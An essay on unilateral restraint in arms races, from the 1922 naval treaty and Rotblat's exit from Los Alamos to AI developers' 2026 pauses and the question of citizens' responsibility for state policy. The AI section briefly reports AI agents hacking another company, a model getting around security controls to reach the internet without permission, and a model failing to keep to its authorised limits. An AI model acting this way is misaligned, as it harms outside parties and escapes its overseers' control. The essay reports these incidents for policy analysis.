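The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave other countries better reasons to join. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the United States and Japan continued large naval building programmes after the war, and Britain felt it had to match them. The race was very expensive for all three. The treaty's preamble, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), lists reducing "the burdens of competition in armament" as one of its aims.

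Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington Conference in November 1921 by proposing that Britain, the United States and Japan build no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and get rid of 66 between them. Britain would keep 22, the United States 18 and Japan 10 (The Spectator, 1921). This was a real sacrifice for the United States, which was in the middle of building ten battleships and six battlecruisers and had completed only one, according to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*. But the United States would stop building only if the others did, so Hughes could make the first offer without any risk of his country being left behind.

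Hughes also proposed fixing the sizes of the three fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. Japan's navy wanted 7, because it calculated that it needed 70 per cent of the American fleet's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The US Navy had made much the same calculation, so the Americans insisted on 6. At the proposed American limit of 500,000 tons, the difference between 6 and 7 was 50,000 tons, or less than one and a half of the largest ships allowed.

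Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the lower figure over his officers' protests. Japan could not easily afford the race, and according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Kato saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet too. In return, he won a ban on further fortifying many Pacific islands. Britain gave up its lead because it expected to come third if the race went on. It also wanted France and Italy to sign, so that it would not be the only European power bound by limits.

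Each of the three main powers joined because it expected to do worse without a treaty. They could check on each other fairly easily, since battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. A country that wanted to leave also had to give two years' notice. But the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the navies began racing to build those instead. A limit on the size of AI training runs might similarly push developers to compete in ways it doesn't cover.

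Japanese officers also resented the ratio, and by 1930 some were openly challenging it. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. The successor treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, opens by naming the heads of state of only the United States, France and Britain. The first treaty had limited battleships for well over a decade, but it couldn't keep Japan in once Japan wanted to leave.

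### Leaders who moved first

Unlike Hughes, whose offer was conditional, President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence, whatever the Soviet Union did. He gave up little, because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. His advisers also feared that by developing such weapons the country was showing poorer states how to get a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Holding back was probably in America's interest even if the Soviet Union kept developing them.

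Nixon backed a British proposal for an international ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union had wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time but dropped that demand in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The convention has no inspection system. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

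The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Some programme scientists later said they had believed the American renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. They may have been sincere, but they would also have wanted an excuse for their work. If Soviet leaders had only been afraid of American cheating, they could have proposed inspections. The deception did the United States little harm, because Nixon's decision to renounce the weapons had never depended on Soviet honesty.

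In August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials replied that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests, that the United States still needed to test its own weapons, and that cheating would be hard to detect. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, and in 1986 Soviet authorities let scientists working with an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic sensors near the main Soviet test site. This weakened the objection about cheating, but the United States kept testing, so verification can't have been the only obstacle. The Soviets resumed testing in February 1987.

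A first move worked much better in 1991. In August, hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and President George H. W. Bush worried about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. On 27 September, Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, and eight days later Gorbachev promised similar cuts. A treaty would probably have taken years to negotiate, and the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months later.

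Gorbachev led the Soviet Union in both 1985 and 1991, but American interests had changed. In 1985, the United States wanted to continue nuclear testing even if the Soviets stopped, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In 1991, both governments had their own reasons to get rid of tactical nuclear weapons, and Bush's announcement gave Gorbachev some assurance that he would not be doing so alone. A leader who moves first can reassure a rival that already wants mutual restraint, but may achieve little with one that would rather keep racing. Defenders of the 1985 moratorium could argue that it prepared opinion for the end of testing, since both countries had stopped by late 1992, but the end of the Cold War is a more obvious cause.

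The 1991 cuts had a weakness too, because neither side inspected the other's. Outside estimates of the Soviet stockpile of tactical nuclear weapons ranged from about 12,000 to more than 20,000, so other countries couldn't tell how many Russia had left. Large nuclear tests are easier to monitor because they shake the ground hundreds of miles away. Biological weapons, which were involved in the worst known cheating in these cases, may be the hardest to monitor because the same factory can make both vaccines and anthrax.

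### The scientist who left the bomb project

Rotblat, who had found the neutrons in Poland, faced a different choice, because he could hold back only his own work. When the idea of a bomb occurred to him in 1939, he tried to put it out of his mind. After Germany invaded Poland that September, he decided that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He reached Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, in early 1944. He soon realized that Germany was unlikely to be close to a bomb, given how much the project required of the United States. He stayed for most of the year anyway, in case the Germans had found a shortcut.

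According to *Rotblat Account*, two events in 1944 changed Rotblat's mind. In March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Late that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb program. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Los Alamos is a rare test of whether people who race because of a rival will stop when the rival does. Many scientists joined the project because they feared a German bomb, and the fear turned out to be groundless. According to *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), Rotblat was the only scientist who quit.

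Rotblat's colleagues most often said they stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

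Early in 1945, Robert Wilson, who led the cyclotron group at Los Alamos, called a meeting to discuss why they were still building a bomb with Germany nearly beaten. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, he recalls that about 20 people came. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had advised him not to hold the meeting, but attended and dominated it. Those present agreed that they should finish and demonstrate the bomb. Their reasoning, which Wilson later called a "rationalization", was that otherwise the army might keep the bomb secret and the new United Nations would plan the peace without knowing it existed.

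Some of these reasons were serious. The war with Japan was killing huge numbers of people, and a secret bomb might have made the peace more dangerous. But many of the scientists had joined for a different reason.

Rotblat's departure did not slow the project. Security officers had compiled a false dossier accusing him of spying, and although they admitted it was worthless, they forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland. He had worked in Wilson's group, so some of the people at Wilson's meeting might have been interested in his reasons. He had more influence later, when he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

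Rotblat's account of why he left may be too simple. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than the version Rotblat published 40 years later, though "no less noble". Papers in Rotblat's archive are also inconsistent with parts of his account.

The scientists who stayed judged themselves in different ways. In the Academy of Achievement's *Glenn Seaborg*, the chemist defends the decision to build the bomb by recalling that "we thought we were losing the race with Adolf Hitler". That justifies starting the work, but is a poor defence of continuing it after Germany's defeat. According to Hodder Education's *Richard Feynman’s legacy*, Feynman regretted that he hadn't stopped to reconsider at that point. He thus faulted himself less for joining the race than for not noticing that his reason for joining had gone. Harold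 Agnew, who later ran Los Alamos, told the San Diego Reader's *Scientists look back on the bomb 40 years later* that he had no regrets.

Rotblat was slow to claim moral superiority. He wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose, because people's moral concepts "seem to get thrown overboard" once a war begins. He concluded that scientists should put most of their effort into preventing such a war.

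## What AI developers and governments have said and done about slowing down

AI developers have argued publicly about slowing down, whereas the scientists at Los Alamos argued in secret about stopping, and Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Anyone can therefore compare AI developers' promises with some of their actions. Outsiders can see when a company releases a product, but they usually have to rely on the company's account of when and why it stopped training a model and what it lost by the delay.

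### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, an open letter called for a pause on the largest AI experiments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that this made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Anthropic nevertheless promised in September 2023 to pause in some circumstances. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development, whatever its rivals did.

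Anthropic withdrew this promise on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with outside review. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive also told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense when competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

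This is a version of the replaceability argument, and it could be right if the rivals are more careless. But keeping the old promise required sacrifice and did not depend on anyone else, so the promise was unusually good evidence that Anthropic was willing to hold back. The new condition may not hold often. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and if a few months isn't a significant lead, Anthropic will almost never have one. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead.

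### Asking for the means to slow down

In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop AI development, and promised to help build systems that would make a slowdown credible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasts this with a report published a day earlier, in which OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. The two positions are compatible, since a company can help design inspections while a government decides whether to require them.

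The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July similarly asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. The number of signatories later reached 1,324, according to the blogger Willison. Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company, thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped with the wording. He also said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, Axios reported.

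Signing the statement did not commit anyone to slowing down. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. His comment points to a gap in the statement, because if the world lacks the tools to slow frontier AI development, the companies with the best engineers and the most knowledge of model training could start building them without waiting for the government.

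Days earlier, nearly every major technology company had signed another letter, urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. According to The AI Daily Brief, OpenAI signed after a short delay and Anthropic didn't sign. Willison quotes Anthropic's reply that it "has never advocated for a ban" on open models. A company can consistently support both letters, but it should be able to explain how a limit on frontier AI would apply to open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

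### Pauses, a resignation and an essay

In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked another company in July. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treated the pause as the first concession in a contest between rivals. Anthropic then disclosed that it had also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents of its own (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

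These pauses count against the claim that no company can slow down at all unless its rivals do. Both companies stopped some of their work for weeks and remained at the frontier. But neither pause was an offer to cooperate with the other company. A company whose models have just broken into someone else's computers has reasons to stop besides cooperation, such as avoiding lawsuits and embarrassment.

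Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly" in a post that The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* examines. He considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operated under, though he did not call it fake. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he also thought the companies were more focused on beating each other.

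Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up something valuable and could no longer profit from a rise in the company's price. His post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do about the danger. That is a fair criticism of the post as a plan, but the post is still useful as testimony, because someone who knows what happens inside a laboratory can report it without knowing the remedy. Another Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned in February with a less specific warning that the "world is in peril" from AI and several other crises, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*.

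Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He said he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had been speeding up AI research considerably since about the summer, and because the July incident suggested that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage within six to 12 months. He now thought that spending an extra year or two on safety could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the first of his three steps, admitting embedded evaluators.

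Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match this step. This is the clearest example in AI of one developer moving first and a rival following. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, but it could give each company some of the evidence it needs about the other. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls both commitments excellent but thinks neither company has fully kept its word. He says the evaluators have not received all the access that employees have, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

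METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* summarises METR's November report. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. Anthropic was therefore speeding up in the same months that its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic let METR publish this unwelcome finding but redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

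Both companies kept releasing products. On 22 September, ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI announced a new model minutes later, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the pacing campaign. An Anthropic manager told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." The distinction is reasonable, but a company that uses it should say what pace it considers safe, because otherwise any speed below the maximum could count as pacing.

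Later in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, after one of them got around security controls and accessed the internet without permission. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the resulting delay as having "a real competitive cost". Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving it probably lost OpenAI sales, but a model that ignores its instructions would also have been a poor product, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss OpenAI accepted for other people's sake.

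In October, Amodei answered critics by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). They included holding back its Mythos model for four months and refusing business from companies under Chinese government control. By Amodei's own estimate, the Mythos delay probably used up much of Anthropic's lead of several months. Rivals could see that the model wasn't on sale, whereas they can't see a pause in training.

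### 30 November

Amodei's second essay described two further steps that Anthropic had taken alone. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt from the wait.

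Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work wasn't good enough by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he considered the six-week delay substantial because American developers are close to each other and rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be about half of it.

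The company says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems and to move dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security. It says more than 100 others will follow. But smaller research projects continued during the delay and would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Amodei recommends that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than Anthropic's own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors. How much a wait costs depends on how useful the new model is. While a company waits, its researchers can still use the old model, so it loses only the extra speed. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, each day of waiting costs 1 − 1/*s* days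 of progress:

| Speed of research with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The 14-day rule therefore slows Anthropic very little if each new model is only somewhat better than the last at AI research. It would slow the company more if models began to improve each other quickly, which is the danger the rule is meant to address. Even then, the delay could not exceed 14 days for each model.

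A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. It called for evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and for requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and will publish its own progress on that measure despite the commercial sensitivity.

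OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and called on every frontier developer to make the same commitment, but it gave no number for any limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Until OpenAI supplies those details, nobody can tell whether the first threshold would restrict its next model.

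OpenAI also complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. If that is true, part of its problem is an assurance game, in which developers who would prefer to hold back together race because they can't see what the others are doing. Both companies had now said publicly that they wanted limits. According to Goodin, two parties who each say they would cooperate ought to find out whether the other means it. The companies have one good reason for not having settled this between themselves. Amodei pointed out in September that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

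### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Google was moving quickly in the same weeks. It had released four new Gemini models in the preceding months, the last on 18 November. In *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, Mathur (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google's AI laboratory in August, called being at the frontier "priority zero". He said that AI was accelerating Google's AI development and that people would continue to oversee the process. The releases show that Anthropic was holding back while a close rival was not, but they don't show that Google took advantage of Anthropic's delay, because Google had finished much of the work on these models before Anthropic disclosed the delay.

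Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected the September proposal. According to Freedom Bunker, he told AI companies to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. ETV Bharat reported that he also cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He has a point that a company doesn't need an agreement to behave carefully. But if each company polices itself in private, its rivals can't tell whether it is holding back, and they still fear falling behind.

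Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded to Amodei's September essay by posting "Dario is right", but the post did not commit xAI to anything. Rivals deciding how fast to go would learn more if xAI had postponed a release or given an evaluator access.

Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese developers released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, all of which anyone could download. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, scored within a point of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. The gap at the frontier may be larger, since American companies hold back some of their strongest models. But the releases make it harder to tell Congress that a 90-day wait would be harmless.

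### Washington and Beijing

President Trump dismissed the call for pacing in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science advisers, argued that if Amodei really believed frontier AI could end humanity, he had no business running Anthropic. Later that month Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Officials who refuse to slow down usually cite China. That excuse is valid only for a government that would slow down if China did. Trump's remark suggests that winning is his goal, so he might keep racing even if China stopped. A government that wanted to use the excuse honestly could make China a specific offer, such as equal limits on the largest training runs with inspectors on both sides, and publish China's reply.

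The White House did take two smaller steps. After President Xi's visit, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Talks and a hotline don't slow anyone down, but someone with a duty to create a missing agreement ought to start with steps like these, and they could let each government find out what the other would accept. American export controls, which Amodei supports, still leave China with less to gain from an agreement.

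Four days after the announcement, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, the Associated Press reported. Amodei considers the accord similar to his own first step. Because all the leading American developers signed, including those whose leaders had rejected pacing, none can complain that it gives the others an advantage. However, the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it sets no limit on speed. The government's process for reviewing new models is also voluntary, and as of August the government had not published the details.

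So far, US states have done more than Congress to regulate AI, but that may change. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions on AI are growing.

### What the critics say

Many critics think the proposed rules would protect the companies that proposed them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that only established developers can afford the lawyers, and that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would enforce the law. *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion on the stock market can afford testing, an embedded evaluator and a long wait, but a newcomer approaching the frontier would face the same costs with much less money.

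Amodei replies that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would leave them fully liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Those conditions protect companies while they are small, but the objection still applies to a newcomer that is about to catch up. A government could address it by charging for tests in proportion to revenue.

Another suspicion is that Anthropic wants the law to hold its rivals back while it catches up. A wait of equal length for every company would be a poor way to do this. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and its rival finishes one in April. If both must wait 90 days, the rival still starts using its model three months after the leader. The wait doesn't change the order of the companies the law covers, and it shrinks their lead only over companies the law doesn't cover.

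The more serious worry therefore concerns China. If a new model would make research twice as fast, each 90-day wait would set American developers back by about 45 days of progress. If Chinese developers advanced at the same underlying speed without waiting, they would close a six-month lead after about four models and a 12-month lead after about eight. If each model sped up research by only a quarter, the six-month lead would last for about ten models. The wait would allow time for safety work in the United States, and an agreement with China would be needed before that time ran out. Thezvi thinks that America's lead is larger than Amodei says and that the United States has other ways to restrain China, so he would accept more delay.

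Other critics object to who is calling for a slowdown. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Amodei led the research team behind GPT-2, which OpenAI in 2019 called too dangerous to release in full. It adds that warnings in 2026 repeatedly came around the time of a product launch or a search for investment, but concedes that it can't prove anyone timed them. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety has declared that Anthropic is not a safe developer. Thezvi objects that Anthropic draws others into the race by racing to lead.

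If Anthropic and OpenAI helped start the race, they have a stronger duty to slow it, because those who contribute more to a problem should do more to solve it. Their history gives outsiders a reason to examine the details of any rule they propose and to have someone else write those details. It is a poor reason to reject a good rule, just as a factory owner's record of pollution is a poor reason to oppose a limit on pollution.

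Sacks's argument is harder to answer. A person who thinks a technology could kill everyone needs a strong justification for building it. Amodei justifies it by arguing that Anthropic lowers the total risk by influencing others, that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable while authoritarian states keep building AI, and that his company would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be made safe. Coxon worked in the same industry and left it. Thezvi notes that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong.

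### How sincere the offers look

As described earlier, an offer is more likely to be sincere if it is public and specific, others can check it, and breaking it has consequences for whoever made it. All the steps below are public, but they meet the other criteria less well.

| Step | How specific it is | Who can check it | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks, then until Anthropic is satisfied | Mostly Anthropic, though it also told investors | None for starting early |
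| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Fixed length, but Anthropic decides what counts as safety work | Anthropic has announced no outside check | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's | The evaluators, who can publish with redactions | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI's September pause | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards | OpenAI | None |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | No threshold or timetable yet | Outsiders will see its published perplexity scores | None proposed |
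| White House accord | Controls and auditors, with no limit on speed | Outside auditors | None in law |

The evidence for Anthropic's delay is stronger than an announcement alone. The company had already disclosed it on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, as a delay of more than a month that might slow its progress relative to competitors. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that something was moved. But nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so the only evidence for the length of the delay is Anthropic's own statement.

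Its share price doesn't show what the delay cost. The shares rose by almost 16 per cent on 30 November, but an index provider added the stock to its global indexes that day, so some funds had to buy it whatever they thought of the essay.

Sincere companies should also take the same position in private as in public. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as its own framework. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing Congress a draft bill that would have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, reporting incidents and outside evaluation. The draft would have let a court halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously hurt. After criticism, an Anthropic employee said the company would revise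 the part on state law, and Amodei's November essay would leave states free to go further in most areas. Companies do change their minds, but legislators should judge Anthropic by the bill text it gives them.

None of these steps includes a conditional offer that a rival could accept. In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, so one uncooperative company could defeat the pledge. The steps it announced in November had no such condition, but they were short. Anthropic could make an offer between the two, such as "we will wait 60 days instead of 14 if OpenAI and Google do the same, and METR may check all three of us". It would lose little if the others refused, and their refusal would show who was unwilling. Competition lawyers might object to a private agreement on these terms, in which case the three companies could ask the government to supervise it.

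## Citizens' responsibility for their state's part in the race

AI companies can blame governments for failing to make common rules, and an elected government can answer that it is doing what voters want. President Trump refuses to slow AI down because he doesn't want China to win. Most Americans don't build AI or make policy, but they pay taxes to a state that races on their behalf. If the race harms people in other countries, they may ask what ordinary Americans did about it.

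### Guilt and membership

The best-known distinctions come from arguments about whether all Germans were guilty of Nazi crimes. A technology race isn't comparable to those crimes, but the distinctions also apply to lesser wrongs. Jaspers, in *The Question of German Guilt* (1946), described four kinds of guilt:

- **Criminal guilt** belongs to people who committed crimes, and courts decide who they are.
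- **Political guilt** belongs to citizens for what their state did while they went along with it.
- **Moral guilt** is a matter for each person's conscience and for friends who know them well.
- **Metaphysical guilt** belongs to everyone who stayed alive when they could have died protesting against the atrocities.

Jaspers thought that only political guilt could be collective. According to *Guilty Subjects and Political Responsibility*, he considered it unjust to attribute the other three kinds of guilt to a whole people, because its members differ and make their own choices. Citizens may still have to answer together for what their common institutions do. For example, if an American AI system did great damage in Brazil, American taxpayers might owe compensation even though few of them had done anything wrong.

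These distinctions are easy to misuse, because a person can choose the mildest of the four kinds of guilt and ignore the rest. Lieb, who studied how Germans reacted to the book, found that they treated it more as a way to deflect accusations than as a call to admit their guilt.

Hannah Arendt worried about people who accept too much guilt. In *Collective Responsibility*, Arendt (1987) wrote, "Where all are guilty, nobody is." She thought the cry "We are all guilty" in post-war Germany had helped to clear the people who really were guilty. *Arendt's Solidarity* notes that she knew that many Germans had supported or tolerated Hitler's conquests but didn't think this made every German guilty of the war or the Holocaust. An AI executive who said that society as a whole had chosen to race would be spreading the guilt in the same way.

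Arendt holds that guilt is personal and requires an act, while political responsibility comes with belonging to a community. Members share responsibility for what the community does even if they did nothing themselves, and can escape it only by leaving the community. On this view, an immigrant who became an American citizen last week would share responsibility for the country's AI policy last year.

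Iris Marion Young kept Arendt's distinction between guilt and political responsibility, but found it mystifying that membership alone could make anyone responsible, so she based responsibility on contribution instead. Suppose an American lives alone in a cabin, pays no tax and uses no AI, while a Canadian invests in American AI companies. Arendt's view gives the American a share of responsibility for American policy and the Canadian none, while Young's view does the opposite. Young's version fits a race better because money and customers cross borders. But membership still matters in practice, since only the American can vote in American elections.

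### Four accounts of what citizens share

Recent philosophers disagree about whether citizens share responsibility for a democratic state's wrongs. To compare their views, imagine three Americans and one citizen of China. The first American votes against politicians who want to race, the second votes for them, and the third pays taxes but takes no interest. The Chinese citizen can't vote the government out. Assume that both states act wrongly by racing, since otherwise there is no wrong to share.

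Anna Stilz argued in 2011 that citizens of a democracy authorise what it does, whether or not they chose to join it. Everyone has a right to freedom, and we need a state to interpret and enforce that right, so a state that does this credibly exercises our rights for us. If it reasonably judges that a hostile regime threatens us and goes to war, we must help repair the damage, even if the judgement was badly wrong. Stilz calls this duty "task-responsibility" and separates it from blame. Without it, she fears, states would become "responsibility-laundering machines" that do grave harm for which nobody is liable.

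Steinhoff, in *Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action*, replies that Stilz's view could turn states into "scapegoating machines". He imagines a Philosopher's Protection Agency that enrols him against his will, charges him fees and protects him better than the police do. The agency mistakenly but reasonably decides that his neighbour plans to shoot him, and takes the neighbour's gun. It seems absurd that Steinhoff should have to compensate the neighbour, because he never authorised the agency. Stilz could answer that citizens of a democracy, unlike the agency's clients, have a vote. That is a real difference, though one vote among more than 150 million is weak authorisation.

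Endre Begby's *Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars* (2012) makes a narrower objection. Begby accepts that Stilz's argument could work for state actions that are unjustified but excusable. However, Begby thinks that few if any real cases qualify, and that the 2003 invasion of Iraq doesn't. A race might qualify if a government had good evidence that its rival would use AI to conquer it and would refuse any agreement. A government that had never seriously offered its rival an agreement would struggle to show that the rival would refuse one.

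Eric Beerbohm goes further than Stilz, because he thinks citizens can share moral responsibility for their state's injustices, not only the cost of repairing them. His book *In Our Name* calls complicity the "professional hazard" of democratic citizenship. Citizens are "coprincipals" in an injustice if they deliberately act together to bring it about, but more often they are accessories, because they choose the representatives who commit it. The American who votes for racing probably believes it protects the free world, so he is likely to be an accessory. He would come closer to being a coprincipal if he voted in a referendum to fund the race, knowing that it wronged people abroad.

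On Beerbohm's view, even an American who votes against racing bears some responsibility, because she supports and benefits from the institutions that carry it out. Not voting doesn't remove that responsibility, since people can become accessories through inaction and ignorance. He thinks citizens should reduce their "complicity footprint" by working out what they think is just and protesting when the state violates it. A reviewer of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worries that this encourages a narcissistic concern with keeping one's hands clean. A voter who cared mainly about her own record might be satisfied with a protest that had no hope of changing policy.

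Avia Pasternak bases citizens' responsibility on their intentions. She extends Christopher Kutz's complicity principle, which concerns intentional participation in a group, to the citizens of a state. People who vote, pay taxes and obey the law usually know that they are helping to keep the state running and that it will sometimes act against their wishes, so Pasternak counts them as authors of its policies, even those they oppose. Schwenkenbecher, in *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, illustrates this with Spain in 2003. Polls found that more than 90 per cent of Spaniards rejected their government's decision to join the war in Iraq, but on Pasternak's account they were still liable, though not to blame, and Spain could have charged them for compensation.

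A citizen shares this kind of responsibility only if her participation is genuine, meaning that she would take part even if she could refuse without unreasonable hardship. Members of oppressed minorities may obey the state only because they have to. Pasternak thinks that charging them an equal share infringes their rights, but that a state can justify doing so. Citizens also don't share this kind of responsibility for what their state does through deep secrecy or deception. If the American government hid a military AI programme from the public, for example, taxpayers wouldn't share it.

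The indifferent taxpayer is a difficult case for Pasternak. Schwenkenbecher points out that some people obey the law out of habit or fear of embarrassment and never think about the state at all. It isn't clear that they intend to take part in anything. But exempting them for thoughtlessness would leave their share of the burden to citizens who do think about the state.

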